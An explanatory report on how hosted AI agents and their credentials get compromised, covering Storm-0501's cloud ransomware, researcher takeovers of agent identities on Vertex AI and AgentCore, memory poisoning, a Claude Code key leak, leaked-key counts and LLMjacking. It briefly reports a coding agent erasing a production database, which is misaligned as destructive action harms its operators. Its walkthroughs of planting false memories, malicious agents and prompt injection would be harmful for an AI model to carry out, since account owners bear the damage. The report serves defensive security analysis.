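There appears to be no published account of an attacker deliberately deleting a hosted agent. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports a different kind of incident, in which a coding agent itself erased the production database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software.

The closest parallel involves ordinary cloud data. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large company by a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501. After taking over part of the company's internal network, the group found a program's account that had the highest administrator role in the company's cloud directory and no second login factor. The group reset the account's password, registered its own second factor, and made itself owner of all the company's subscriptions on Azure,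 Microsoft's cloud.

The group copied the company's data to its own servers, then began deleting the originals and their backups. Some deletions failed because the company had put locks on resources or made stored data unalterable for a set period. The group used its administrator rights to remove many of these protections. Where protections remained, it encrypted the data with a new key and deleted the key. According to Microsoft, this last step doesn't work because Azure keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days by default. The group demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams from an account it had taken over.

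The case shows that criminals will destroy cloud resources for money and that a lock offers little protection if the stolen account can remove it. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the group had full control of the company's cloud, far more than a typical leaked key gives, and went after data the company could not recreate. A company with a copy of its agent's definition would have little reason to pay to get the agent back, though it might pay to recover the agent's memory or conversations.

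### Stopping an agent quickly

The owner needs to be able to stop an agent at once, for instance if a thief is using the refund agent to pay out money. A rule that made deletion slow or difficult would get in the way if deletion were the only way to stop the agent. But deletion often doesn't stop work in progress. Archiving an Anthropic agent leaves existing sessions running, and deleting an OpenAI vault neither stops a running session nor cancels its tokens with the services that issued them.

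Both companies provide a separate way to stop a session. OpenAI lets the owner cancel the agent's current turn and keep the conversation. Anthropic lets the owner interrupt the session, but this doesn't end a "workflow run", in which the agent has handed work to other agents. Anthropic tells customers to message the agent and ask it to stop its runs, or to wait for them to finish. If a thief has rewritten the agent's instructions, the owner can hardly rely on it to comply.

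The shop can restrain the agent more dependably from outside, by cancelling the payment company's key or withdrawing the role's permission to call the model. It can reverse either step later by issuing a new key or restoring the permission. A thief with the same powers could cause an outage but wouldn't destroy anything. The shop can therefore give its staff easy access to these controls and restrict permanent deletion much more tightly, for example with policies that deny it to most users.

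A recovery period, like the one Azure has for encryption keys, would ease the conflict further. The owner could delete a hijacked agent immediately, and could also restore one that a thief had deleted. The deletion references for the older Bedrock service, Google Cloud and Foundry do not describe such a period.

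## Takeovers demonstrated by security researchers

A thief can sometimes get more from a credential than its stated permissions allow. Between January and June 2026, researchers at four security companies published tests in which they started with modest permissions, or none, and gained access to an agent's identity, its memory or a developer's API key. All four sell security products, and their researchers worked in accounts and on machines they controlled. The tests show that these attacks can work, but not how many companies are vulnerable or whether any thief has used them.

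### From one agent to a whole Google Cloud project

Two of the studies concern Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for models and agents, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Developers can write an agent's tools as ordinary Python code, which Google runs on a machine it manages. The machine runs under an identity, and any code on it, including a tool's code, can get that identity's current token from an internal address called the metadata service.

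By default, the identity is a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* says that a customer's deployed agents share this account. A token taken from one agent therefore gives the same access as a token from any other agent in the project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's resources.

In *Double Agent*, an XM Cyber study, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) started with permission to update an existing agent. They used it to add a remote shell, a program that accepts commands from another computer, to the code of an ordinary currency-conversion tool. The shell opened when they asked the agent a question that made it use the tool, and a customer's question would have had the same effect. They then used the shell to request the service agent's token.

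The researchers also looked for the smallest set of permissions the attack required, and found that it needed no storage permissions in the victim's project. Google's deployment process copies the agent's code through a storage bucket, and it accepted a public bucket from any account.

The token gave them access to the project's agent conversations and memories, and to the files in its storage buckets. In their summary, they mention only reading this material. But the permissions they list also include updating conversations and performing every operation on memories, so a thief could presumably plant or erase memories too. The listed storage permissions allow only reading.

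Suppose the shop had moved its refund agent to Google and ran a second agent in the same project to draft letters to suppliers. A thief who could update agents could tamper with the letter-writing agent and use it to read the refund agent's conversations, without touching the refund agent itself, whose behaviour the shop's staff watch closely.

XM Cyber describes the attacker as having "minimal permissions". This understates the attacker's initial access, as the company's article on Bedrock also did, because updating an agent requires a management permission. But the description is fairer for Google Cloud, where the ordinary user role includes that permission.

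Shparaga and Hasson's other test, which required less access, involved Ray, a software library for spreading machine-learning work across many computers that Vertex AI offers as a managed service. Someone with the platform's read-only Viewer role could click a link in the web console and get a command line with full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster. They could then use that machine's token to read and write storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

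The token's account also had permission to issue tokens for other accounts, some of which might have been much more powerful. The researchers tried this and failed because the token's "scopes", which limit the services a token works with regardless of its account's permissions, excluded such operations. A Ray cluster is not an agent, but if the shop's agent loaded its skills from a bucket in the project, an attacker with write access to storage could presumably rewrite them. XM Cyber did not test that step.

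In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, a study of the same service agent. The team deployed its own agent instead of altering an existing one, and gave it a tool that fetched the token and returned it to anyone who called the agent. This attack requires permission to deploy an agent, but an outsider might get a company to deploy a malicious agent for them. Developers share ready-made agents, and Unit 42 warns that attackers can disguise a malicious one as a useful one.

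With the token, Unit 42 could read every storage bucket in the project. The four storage permissions it lists only allow the holder to list and read buckets and files, so a thief could use them to copy the shop's order exports but not to change or erase them. Unit 42's description of this as going "from agent to storage admin" is therefore too strong.

The token also gave Unit 42 access to part of Google's own infrastructure. Unit 42 downloaded private container images, the packaged software from which Google runs its customers' agents, and discovered others. It also read the storage of the Google-managed project that hosted its agent. One file there held the agent's code in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when loaded. An attacker who replaced that file might gain lasting control of the agent, but Unit 42 did not test this.

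The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and the customer could not narrow them. But using those scopes also requires IAM permission, which the service agent does not have by default, so the team could not access the company's Workspace data. Google also refused the team access to another of its restricted buckets, which was named in a deployment file.

The most serious risk was that an attacker could alter the production images and so reach other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that it has controls, which nobody can override, that prevent the service agent from changing those images. Unit 42 accepts this, but the evidence is Google's assurance, and the study reports no attempt to change an image.

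One team altered an agent and the other deployed one, but both captured the same account and listed the same storage permissions for it. The basic finding is therefore better supported than most results from a single security company.

### From one agent to its neighbours on AWS

Unit 42's April 2026 study of AgentCore assumes that an attacker already controls one agent, by whatever means, and examines what else the attacker can reach with that agent's identity.

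AWS offered developers a "starter toolkit", a command-line program that sets up an agent and everything it needs. If the developer did not name a role for the agent, the toolkit created one. Unit 42 found that this role's permissions applied to every resource of a given kind in the account, not just the agent's own.

| Permission in the toolkit's role | What it opened to an attacker | What the attacker still needed |
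|---|---|---|
| Download any container image | Other agents' code and files, and those of unrelated programs | Nothing more, once the image was identified |
| Read and write any agent's memory | Other agents' conversations and what they remember | The ID of the memory store |
| Call any agent | Other agents' tools, used under their own identities | A request that the other agent would carry out |
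| Run code in any code interpreter | The access of that interpreter's role | An interpreter with a more powerful role |

The permission over memory was hard to exploit by itself, because an attacker had to know the memory store's unique ID. The permission over images let the attacker get that ID by downloading the container image that another AgentCore agent runs from. The image Unit 42 downloaded contained a settings file that included the memory ID. With the ID, the attacker could read the agent's memory or add to it.

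If the shop ran both the refund agent and an agent that tells customers its opening hours on AgentCore, it might take little care over securing the second, which handles nothing valuable. An attacker who took over the opening-hours agent could find the refund agent's memory ID in the refund agent's image and add a false memory that a certain customer is owed money. The attacker could do this without holding the refund agent's credentials or changing its instructions or code.

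The attacker could also have the opening-hours agent request a refund from the refund agent. The refund agent would then be a confused deputy, acting under its own identity for a caller with no right to refunds. Its instructions would still include the 30-day rule and $200 limit, so the attacker would have to get the model to ignore them or stay within them.

A code interpreter, the sandbox where an agent runs code, has a separate role from the agent's. This route helps an attacker only if some interpreter in the account has permissions the captured agent lacks.

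Unit 42 named the combination "Agent God Mode" and wrote that it lets one agent compromise every other AgentCore agent in the account. This is true in the sense that an attacker can use the other agents or tamper with their memory, but none of the permissions Unit 42 describes lets the attacker rewrite their instructions or delete them.

Unit 42 demonstrated downloading an image and recovering a memory ID, and described the remaining steps from the policy's text. Torkura (2026) carried out all four steps in *AgentCore or AgentSore*. Kennedy Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks, including this test. The test creates an attacking agent and a victim agent in the same account and gives the attacker the toolkit's role.

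A single request returned the victim agent's conversation history, which contained working API credentials, revenue figures and identity checks. Mitigant had set up the victim agent, so these contents only illustrate what a real agent's memory could hold. The attacking agent then wrote an instruction into the victim's memory. AgentCore, which condenses conversations into lasting records, turned the instruction into one of these records, so it persisted into later sessions. The run took about four minutes, of which the attack took less than one and setting up the agents took most of the rest.

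Torkura's main addition is an account of what the owner would see in the logs afterwards. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records when someone creates or manages AgentCore resources. It records memory reads and writes, code interpreter starts and agent calls only if the customer turns on a further category of logging. Even then, AWS blanks out the text written to memory. The shop's log could show that the opening-hours agent had written to the refund agent's memory, but the shop would have to examine the memory itself to learn what the agent had written.

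### A developer's key exposed by a project file

The attacker in Check Point's study starts with no access to the victim's cloud account. The study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a developer's own computer. A software project can include a Claude Code settings file so that everyone on a team uses the same configuration. An attacker only has to get a malicious settings file into a project that the developer will open, for example by publishing a useful-looking tool or proposing a change to an existing project.

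In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) changed the setting that controls where Claude Code sends its requests, pointing it to their own server. When a developer opened a project, Claude Code began sending requests before the developer could answer the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Each request included the developer's full Anthropic API key in plaintext. The key is a bearer token, so whoever ran the server could use it.

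Donenfeld and Vanunu had already reported two other flaws that let a project's settings run commands on the developer's computer. In one case, the commands ran once the developer accepted the trust prompt, although the prompt suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. In the other, they ran before the developer could read the prompt. The researchers took complete control of the test machine this way. On a real developer's machine, an attacker could presumably also copy any stored AWS or Google credentials, which may give access to more than the Anthropic key does.

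To test what an attacker could do with a stolen API key, the researchers created a workspace with two keys. Anthropic ties uploaded files to the workspace rather than to the key used to upload them, so either key could be used to see and delete files uploaded with the other. Customers cannot download files they have uploaded, but they can download files that Claude's code-running tool creates. The researchers got around the restriction by asking Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool, which produced an identical file they could download.

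Donenfeld and Vanunu do not call this last step a flaw, because they regard the download rule as a design choice and not a security boundary. They reason that someone who can upload files to a workspace usually has the originals. A thief does not, but can use the copying trick to get the contents of every file in the workspace. The thief could also plant files, fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage, or use up the account's credit until its programs stopped working.

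The study did not cover hosted agents, which a workspace key also gives access to. If a developer at the shop had opened the wrong project while using the key for the refund agent's workspace, they would have put the agent at risk without visiting the account where it runs.

Anthropic treated all three problems as flaws in its product, fixed them and published notices about them. Check Point reported the key exposure on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on December 28. Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer chooses to trust the project. The first of the two earlier fixes took 36 days and made the warning more explicit. The second took 19 days and stopped a project's tool servers from starting before the developer approves them. Check Point published its account in February 2026, after all three fixes.

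Even after the fixes, a developer who agrees to trust a malicious project could presumably still send it the key. The fixes also address only how the key leaked, so a key stolen another way would give access to as much of the workspace as before.

### Whether the defaults are a flaw

Google told XM Cyber that its services were "working as intended", and passed the report to the product team to decide whether anything needed fixing. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers give agents their own account with narrower permissions. It also changed how its development kit deploys agents, and Unit 42 notes that the code it published may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say that this stopped the attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes the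 remedy as a change to the documentation, although the headline suggests a repair.

Unit 42 reported its AgentCore findings to AWS on November 17, 2025, and AWS sent its explanation on January 28, 2026. AWS agreed that the toolkit's roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. It said customers should never use the roles in production and added a warning to its documentation.

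The providers have a reasonable case. Someone allowed to change a program's code can normally use whatever access the program has, as with the refund function on Lambda. A toolkit for trying out a new service is little use if the first agent fails because it lacks a permission, and customers of both companies can substitute an identity with fewer permissions. In all of the Google and AWS tests, the researchers started with a permission that a customer had granted or an agent they already controlled, rather than breaking in from outside.

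Google may have intended the service to work this way, as it told XM Cyber, but that does not answer the complaint that the design gives developers access nobody granted them. Google's own rules for custom service accounts support the complaint. According to Google Cloud, a developer who deploys an agent under such an account needs a separate permission to use it, and AWS likewise requires permission to pass a role to Bedrock. These checks are meant to stop people from borrowing an identity more powerful than their own. Shparaga and Hasson met no such check with the default service agent, and gained access that their starting permission did not include. A customer who checked the list of who may open the project's storage would not find the developer on it.

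The dispute with AWS is narrower, since AWS concedes that the role is too broad. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* agrees with AWS that the fix is to restrict permissions, not to issue a patch. They still leave open whether a warning is enough. AppSec Labs thinks it isn't, because development teams are in a hurry to put agents into production and want a kit that is quick and ready to use. Torkura makes a similar point about organisations that missed the warning when they deployed.

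AWS added its warning after Unit 42's report, which supports the critics. In September 2025, AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* recommended the toolkit's default deployment mode and called it "suitable for production". The phrase referred to how the toolkit builds and hosts an agent, not to the role. But a developer who followed the recommendation without naming a role would have received the broad one, and nothing would have gone wrong to alert them to it.

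None of the critics says how many production agents run under a default identity. Their prediction that customers will keep unsafe defaults is plausible, since keeping a default takes no effort, but nobody in the dispute has measured whether customers do.

### Whether the defaults have changed

As of August 2026, Google Cloud still assigned agents the shared service agent by default. The set-up guide does not show whether that account can still read every bucket, because the account's exact permissions are in a separate list.

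Google now recommends a separate identity for each agent, which by default can reach only that agent's own conversations, memories and sandboxes. An attacker who tampered with the letter-writing agent would then not gain access to the refund agent's conversations. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended the feature for test environments only. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* has since announced that it is generally available for hosted agents. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the developer must still select it when creating the agent, so a company that accepts the defaults does not get it.

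AWS's *Runtime Permissions* recommends the newer AgentCore CLI for new projects, although in June 2026 the old toolkit could still create a role automatically. That same month, AWS described the policies that the CLI creates as meant for development and testing, and unsuitable for production. According to a hardening guide hosted by Tessl, the role that the CLI creates for an agent can run any foundation model.

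The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is much narrower than the one Unit 42 examined. It doesn't let an agent access other agents' memories or call those agents. It does let the agent download images from every repository in the account, although AWS advises allowing only the agent's own repository in production. Under this role, an attacker in the opening-hours agent could copy the refund agent's image, along with any secrets the shop had left in it, but could not use the memory ID found there. However, AWS's programs may generate a different role from the published sample. Torkura's June 2026 article describes the toolkit as supplying the broad role.

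The sample also includes a permission that lets the agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying that user's ID, without proof from an identity provider that the user has logged in. AWS advises customers whose applications receive signed login tokens to deny this permission explicitly in production, but developers who copy the sample unchanged grant it.

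## How many usable credentials are exposed

Developers often write keys and passwords directly into their code or settings files. Once those files are public, anyone can copy the credentials without breaking in. Several companies and university groups have counted such leaks, but they searched different places, and only some checked whether the credentials still worked.

### Public code

The largest count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers GitHub, the biggest site for sharing code. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked "secrets", which grant access to a system, such as API keys, tokens and passwords. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, or about 15 per 1,000 commits.

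Not all of these secrets worked. GitGuardian counts keys with a distinctive format without checking that they were valid. It counts the kinds of secrets that its software often misidentifies only if they were valid when they first appeared. About 45% of the total are "generic" secrets, such as passwords and private keys, which don't follow any one service's format and which GitGuardian can't test automatically.

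*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the figure in the previous edition of GitGuardian's report is a vendor's measurement rather than a census, because it depends on what the software can detect and how it handles duplicates. For example, that edition counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but the new edition puts the 2024 figure at about 21 million, after GitGuardian improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its older data. The 34% rise that GitGuardian reports for 2025 is measured against the lower number.

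Of the 2025 secrets, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than the year before. Some of that growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year. The company doesn't say how many of these keys worked.

Leaked secrets can stay usable for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. That percentage applies only to the confirmed secrets, although GitGuardian applies it to all secrets leaked in 2022 in one of its headings.

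GitGuardian also searched self-hosted code servers and container registries that companies had left open to the internet by mistake. It found 80,000 credentials there, of which 10,000 worked. Cloud credentials were much more likely to work than average, with 47% of those on the code servers and 60% of those in container images still working. They are probably the most relevant to hosted agents, because they can carry management permissions, unlike most other secrets.

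Machines that build and release software also hold many secrets. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid, in data that the malicious program Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 computers through tampered software packages. Of those computers, 59% were build machines rather than personal ones. At the shop, a build machine would probably hold the credential that can update the refund agent and put the new version into service. GitGuardian's breakdown of the valid secrets lists tokens for code-hosting sites but doesn't give the number of cloud credentials.

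### Public web pages

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, counted only credentials that they had tested. They searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services, using the pages as a browser had loaded them in September 2025. Their software found about 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked.

Fewer than one in a thousand candidates worked, but most of the failures had never been keys. The software's pattern for GitHub tokens also matches tracking IDs and other long strings common on web pages, and its pattern for the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare has a similar problem. Excluding those two services, 1,609 of the remaining 7,518 candidates worked, or about 21%.

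For OpenAI, 181 of 1,037 keys worked, and for AWS, 283 of 1,515 did. The others had the right format, but their owners had already revoked or replaced them. The working credentials had been on the web for 12 months on average. After Demir and colleagues notified the sites, owners removed about half of these credentials within two weeks.

To test an AWS key, the researchers asked AWS which account it belonged to. This harmless test showed that a key worked, but not what it could do. Any of the 283 keys might administer every agent in a company's account or only read a folder of product photos.

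Other leaked keys were safe to publish when their owners published them. For years, Google told developers that they could put the API keys for services such as Google Maps in a web page's code, because the keys only identified the project to bill. Google later let the same type of key open Gemini, its family of models. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that switching on Gemini in a project could give the project's existing keys access to it without any warning to the owner.

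Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live API keys that gave access to Gemini. It checked the keys by using them to request a list of models from the Gemini API, according to Willison (2026). Someone with such a key could run models at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini. One of the keys was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

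Google first told Truffle Security that this was intended, then reclassified it as a bug in December 2025 and began blocking exposed keys from Gemini, so fewer of the 2,863 keys probably work with Gemini today. Another security company, Quokka, found over 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of those keys that could use Gemini.

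Agents can also post keys themselves. Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents can post. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the site's first nine days and found 572 strings that looked like API keys. The strings came from 101 of the site's 27,269 agents, and at least one was in Anthropic's format.

The researchers did not test any of these strings, so some may have been invented examples. The same string may also appear many times, because about half of all comments on the site were exact copies of others. The search covered only what agents had posted, not the site's database, which was exposed in a separate incident.

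### Credentials for agents' tools

Agents often reach their tools through small programs, called tool servers, that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A user typically lists these servers in a settings file, and the instructions for some popular ones include putting the API key in the same file. If the user then publishes the file with the rest of a project, the key becomes public.

In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working ones, and connection details for PostgreSQL databases made up another 14%. Keys for the web-search and retrieval services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave accounted for about a third.

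Almost all of these appear to be tool credentials. Someone with the connection details for the shop's order database could read customers' orders, and perhaps change them, without access to the refund agent. If they changed the orders, the agent would base refunds on the false data even though its instructions were the same. A stolen search key would do much less harm, since it mostly lets a thief search the web at the owner's expense.

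Leaks of this kind are likely to continue, because many tool servers are built around keys that don't expire. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that seemed to contain tool servers. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells security for such credentials. A language model read each repository's description file and discarded about 30% of the repositories because they did not contain a real server.

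| What the server needs | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| A fixed API key or access token | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| A credential of unknown type | 26.4% |
| No credential | About 12% |

Fixed keys and tokens outnumber OAuth by about six to one if the unknown group is left out. But that group is large enough to change the ratio substantially, and Skverer acknowledges that the model may have had trouble classifying credentials. The sample also favours popular projects, because GitHub returns only the first 1,000 results of a search and Skverer sorted them by popularity.

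The survey measures how developers designed their servers, not how many keys have leaked. A user can keep a fixed key safe. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. This keeps the key out of the server's code, but the user still has to store it somewhere, often in a settings file.

### Skills that leak credentials

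An agent's skills can leak credentials in more ways than a settings file can. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on February 12, 2026.

The researchers first filtered the skills without running them. A keyword search for credential names and formats left 8,679. They then kept skills whose text mentioned a credential near a verb such as "send" or "log", or contained phrases typical of prompt injection or deception. They also kept skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156.

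They ran each of these skills in an isolated container with Claude Code and a set of fake credentials. Each fake credential carried a unique marker, so the researchers could tell which skill had leaked it. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with a malicious instruction hidden in the material it had to process. 1,427 skills showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or in any of the attacks, and these went on to the next stage.

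Three of the researchers then reviewed these skills by hand. They cleared 907, including some that only sent a key to the service it was meant for. Of the remaining 520, they judged 437 to be careless and 83 malicious. The 520 make up 3.1% of the sample, and at that rate the whole marketplace would contain about 5,200 such skills.

Most of the careless leaks came from debug logging. Developers often make a program print values such as a login token to check that it works, and they may forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's software captures what a skill prints and adds it to the model's input. Anyone who can question the agent, or plant an instruction for it, may then be able to get the token. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the user's access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

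Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in careless skills, or 73.5%. The share falls to 59% when the 337 problems in malicious skills are included.

Only 107 of the 520 skills, or 0.6% of all skills sampled, had a secret written into their published files, and Chen and colleagues report no test of whether those secrets worked. The other skills had no key to steal until someone installed them and supplied one.

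The study also calls 89.6% of the leaked credentials "immediately exploitable". This figure is the share of affected skills (466 of 520) that leaked credentials while running in a sandbox, which contained only fake ones. The researchers say these leaks happened in normal use, but they classify 237 of the 520 skills as leaking reliably only under attack.

Deleting a secret from a skill often leaves it publicly visible. After the researchers reported the skills with hardcoded secrets, developers fixed 91.6% of them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is a copy of a project that someone else controls, and it doesn't automatically receive changes made to the original. The original project's history also keeps the old version of the file. In a test described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an AI agent recovered a key that had been deleted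 one commit after it was added. The owner can make every copy useless by revoking the key with the service that issued it.

### Keys to many accounts at once

An agent that works across email, chat and a customer database needs a credential for each. Platforms such as Composio, Nango and Arcade manage these credentials for the developer, who then needs only the platform's API key.

Suppose the shop connected its refund agent to the payment company, its mailbox and its staff chat through one of these platforms. If the platform's key leaked, a thief might be able to issue refunds, as with the payment company's own key, and also read the mailbox and message the staff. Platform keys are therefore more dangerous than most of the other credentials in these counts, though there are far fewer of them.

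In *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Morag (2026), who works for the data-security company Cyera, tested what an outsider could do with a full-access Composio key. The researchers created the key in Cyera's own lab and connected accounts at Gmail, GitHub and CircleCI, a service for building and releasing software. A single read-only request returned the credentials for all three services, and another fetched the last ten emails.

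A thief can use the credentials stored in Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults but cannot retrieve them. With Composio, the thief got the credentials themselves, so the owner would have to replace the platform key and also revoke access separately at Google, GitHub and CircleCI to cut off the thief's access. The researchers gave their key full access for the test, whereas Composio gives new keys no access by default. For Arcade and Nango, Morag relies on the companies' documentation instead of a test.

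Morag gives little idea of how many platform keys are exposed. Morag mentions "thousands of exposed credentials" in the article's introduction, but describes hundreds of public files and dozens of API keys in the main text, without saying how many places Cyera searched or how many of the keys worked. Some of the keys were for search services such as Tavily and Exa. A thief could mostly use these to run through the owner's allowance, but Morag doesn't separate them from the keys that open connected accounts.

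### From a count to a risk

An exposed key can endanger an agent only if it works and lets its holder run the agent's model, reach its tools or change its definition. The table shows how much of this each count establishes.

| Credentials | Found | Working | Can use a model | Can reach tools | Can change an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in public GitHub commits | 28.65 million | No total | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
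| Secrets in tool-server settings files | 24,008 | 2,117 | Unknown | Most of the 2,117, by opening the tool's service directly | Unknown |
| OpenAI keys on web pages | 1,037 | 181 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AWS keys on web pages | 1,515 | 283 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google keys on web pages | No total | 2,863 | 2,863 (could list Gemini's models) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Secrets written into sampled skills | 249 cases in 107 skills | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
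| Keys for integration and search platforms | Dozens | Unknown | Unknown | Shown only for Cyera's own test key | Unknown |
| Key-like strings on Moltbook | 572 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No row has data in the last column. Applying a rate from one column to the next wouldn't give the missing numbers, because a credential can allow one kind of access without the others. For example, a database password gives access to a tool but can't run a model, and a Bedrock API key can run a model but can't edit an agent.

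Each of the 181 working OpenAI keys could change a saved agent only if it had permission to do so and its project contained one. Nobody has published how often either condition holds, so anywhere from zero to all 181 keys might be able to change an agent. For the AWS keys, the range is zero to 283.

These limits apply only to what the researchers searched, and the true number of exposed keys is certainly higher. Demir and colleagues saw signs of 557 types of credential on web pages but tested keys for only 14 services. Private code may contain more secrets than public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A secret that nobody has validated may also be dangerous. Among its customers' open cases, GitGuardian counted 1.3 million secrets that it could not test, and it rated 17,000 of them as critical.

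The number of keys that can change an agent can also grow without any new leak. Suppose an administrator at the shop published an AWS access key in 2022, and nobody ever revoked it. AWS didn't offer Bedrock Agents until November 2023, so at first the key posed no risk to an agent. If the administrator had full permissions in the account, anyone with the key could have controlled the refund agent from the day the shop created it.

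Outside researchers would find it hard to fill in the last column, because they would have to look around in a stranger's account to learn whether the stranger's key can edit an agent. That goes well beyond the harmless checks that Demir and colleagues limited themselves to. Providers could fill it in more easily, because they know what each key permits and which accounts contain agents. AWS already quarantines users whose keys it finds on GitHub, and it could count how many of those users had permission to update an agent.

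## What thieves have been seen doing with stolen keys

Researchers who find someone else's key stop after confirming that it works, so security teams learn what thieves do next from the logs of compromised accounts and from decoys. A decoy is a key or server with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. In the cases published since 2024, thieves mostly used stolen credentials to run models, copy data and collect more credentials.

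### Running models at the victim's expense

Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in a May 2024 report to describe using stolen credentials to run large language models at the account owner's expense. The thieves had taken cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services. On AWS, they sent a deliberately invalid request and used the error message to tell whether a key could run the model, so they could sort their keys without running a model.

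Sysdig also found signs of a program that puts a pool of keys behind one address. Such a program lets customers use the models without seeing the keys, and Sysdig concluded that the thieves meant to sell access. The program rejects AWS keys from accounts that record the text of model calls, and the thieves checked for that setting. This steers them towards victims who can't find out later what the models produced.

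Sysdig estimated that a victim could, in the worst case, be charged over $46,000 a day. It assumed that a thief ran Claude 2 in four regions at the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute (tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers charge), and that tokens cost an average of 1.6 cents per 1,000.

Another security company, Permiso, published an AWS key on GitHub as a decoy on June 25, 2024, and recorded the prompts to learn what thieves wanted the models for, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Thieves tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual role play with invented characters, which suggested that someone was running a chatbot service on the stolen access. AWS told Permiso about the leak on the first day but did not apply its quarantine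 policy until August 1.

Reselling access has since become an organised trade. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar described a supply chain running from scanners that searched the internet for open AI servers to a marketplace called silver.inc, which sold access to more than 30 model providers at a discount of 40–60%. Many of the servers had no login, so the thieves often didn't need a key.

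Thieves now test stolen keys almost at once. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger hrbrmstr, describes a bot that took 53 decoy AWS keys over six days and tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds. It called Bedrock's cheapest model, which would suit a quick check before resale. The decoy keys had no permission to run models, so it is unknown what the thief would have done next.

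### From a public bucket to administrator access

In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Sysdig researchers Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed one thief's break-in on November 28, 2025, at a company they do not name. The company had left an IAM user's access keys in public storage buckets, alongside documents for its AI models. That user could read almost everything in the account, had limited access to Bedrock and could change the code of Lambda functions.

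The thief first tried and failed to take on roles with names such as "admin". They then replaced the code of an existing function three times before getting what they wanted. The function ran under an administrator role, so the new code could create an access key for an administrator and return it to the thief. This took eight minutes from the theft of the first key.

This thief wanted the role the function ran under and had no interest in what the function did. The function was named EC2-init, which suggests that it set up servers and had no connection with an agent. A thief with the same permission at the shop could redirect refunds.

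Brucato and Clark say the thief used 19 identities. Fourteen of these are separate sessions under only six roles, and the other five are IAM users, one of which the thief created. The thief therefore used 11 distinct roles and users, which is still too many for the company to have ended the break-in by cancelling the original key.

With administrator access, the thief copied stored secrets, logs, function code and internal files. They confirmed that the account did not record model calls, then ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. For some Claude models, they had to accept terms in AWS's marketplace on the victim's behalf. They also rented a machine with eight graphics processors at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, but Sysdig could not establish why.

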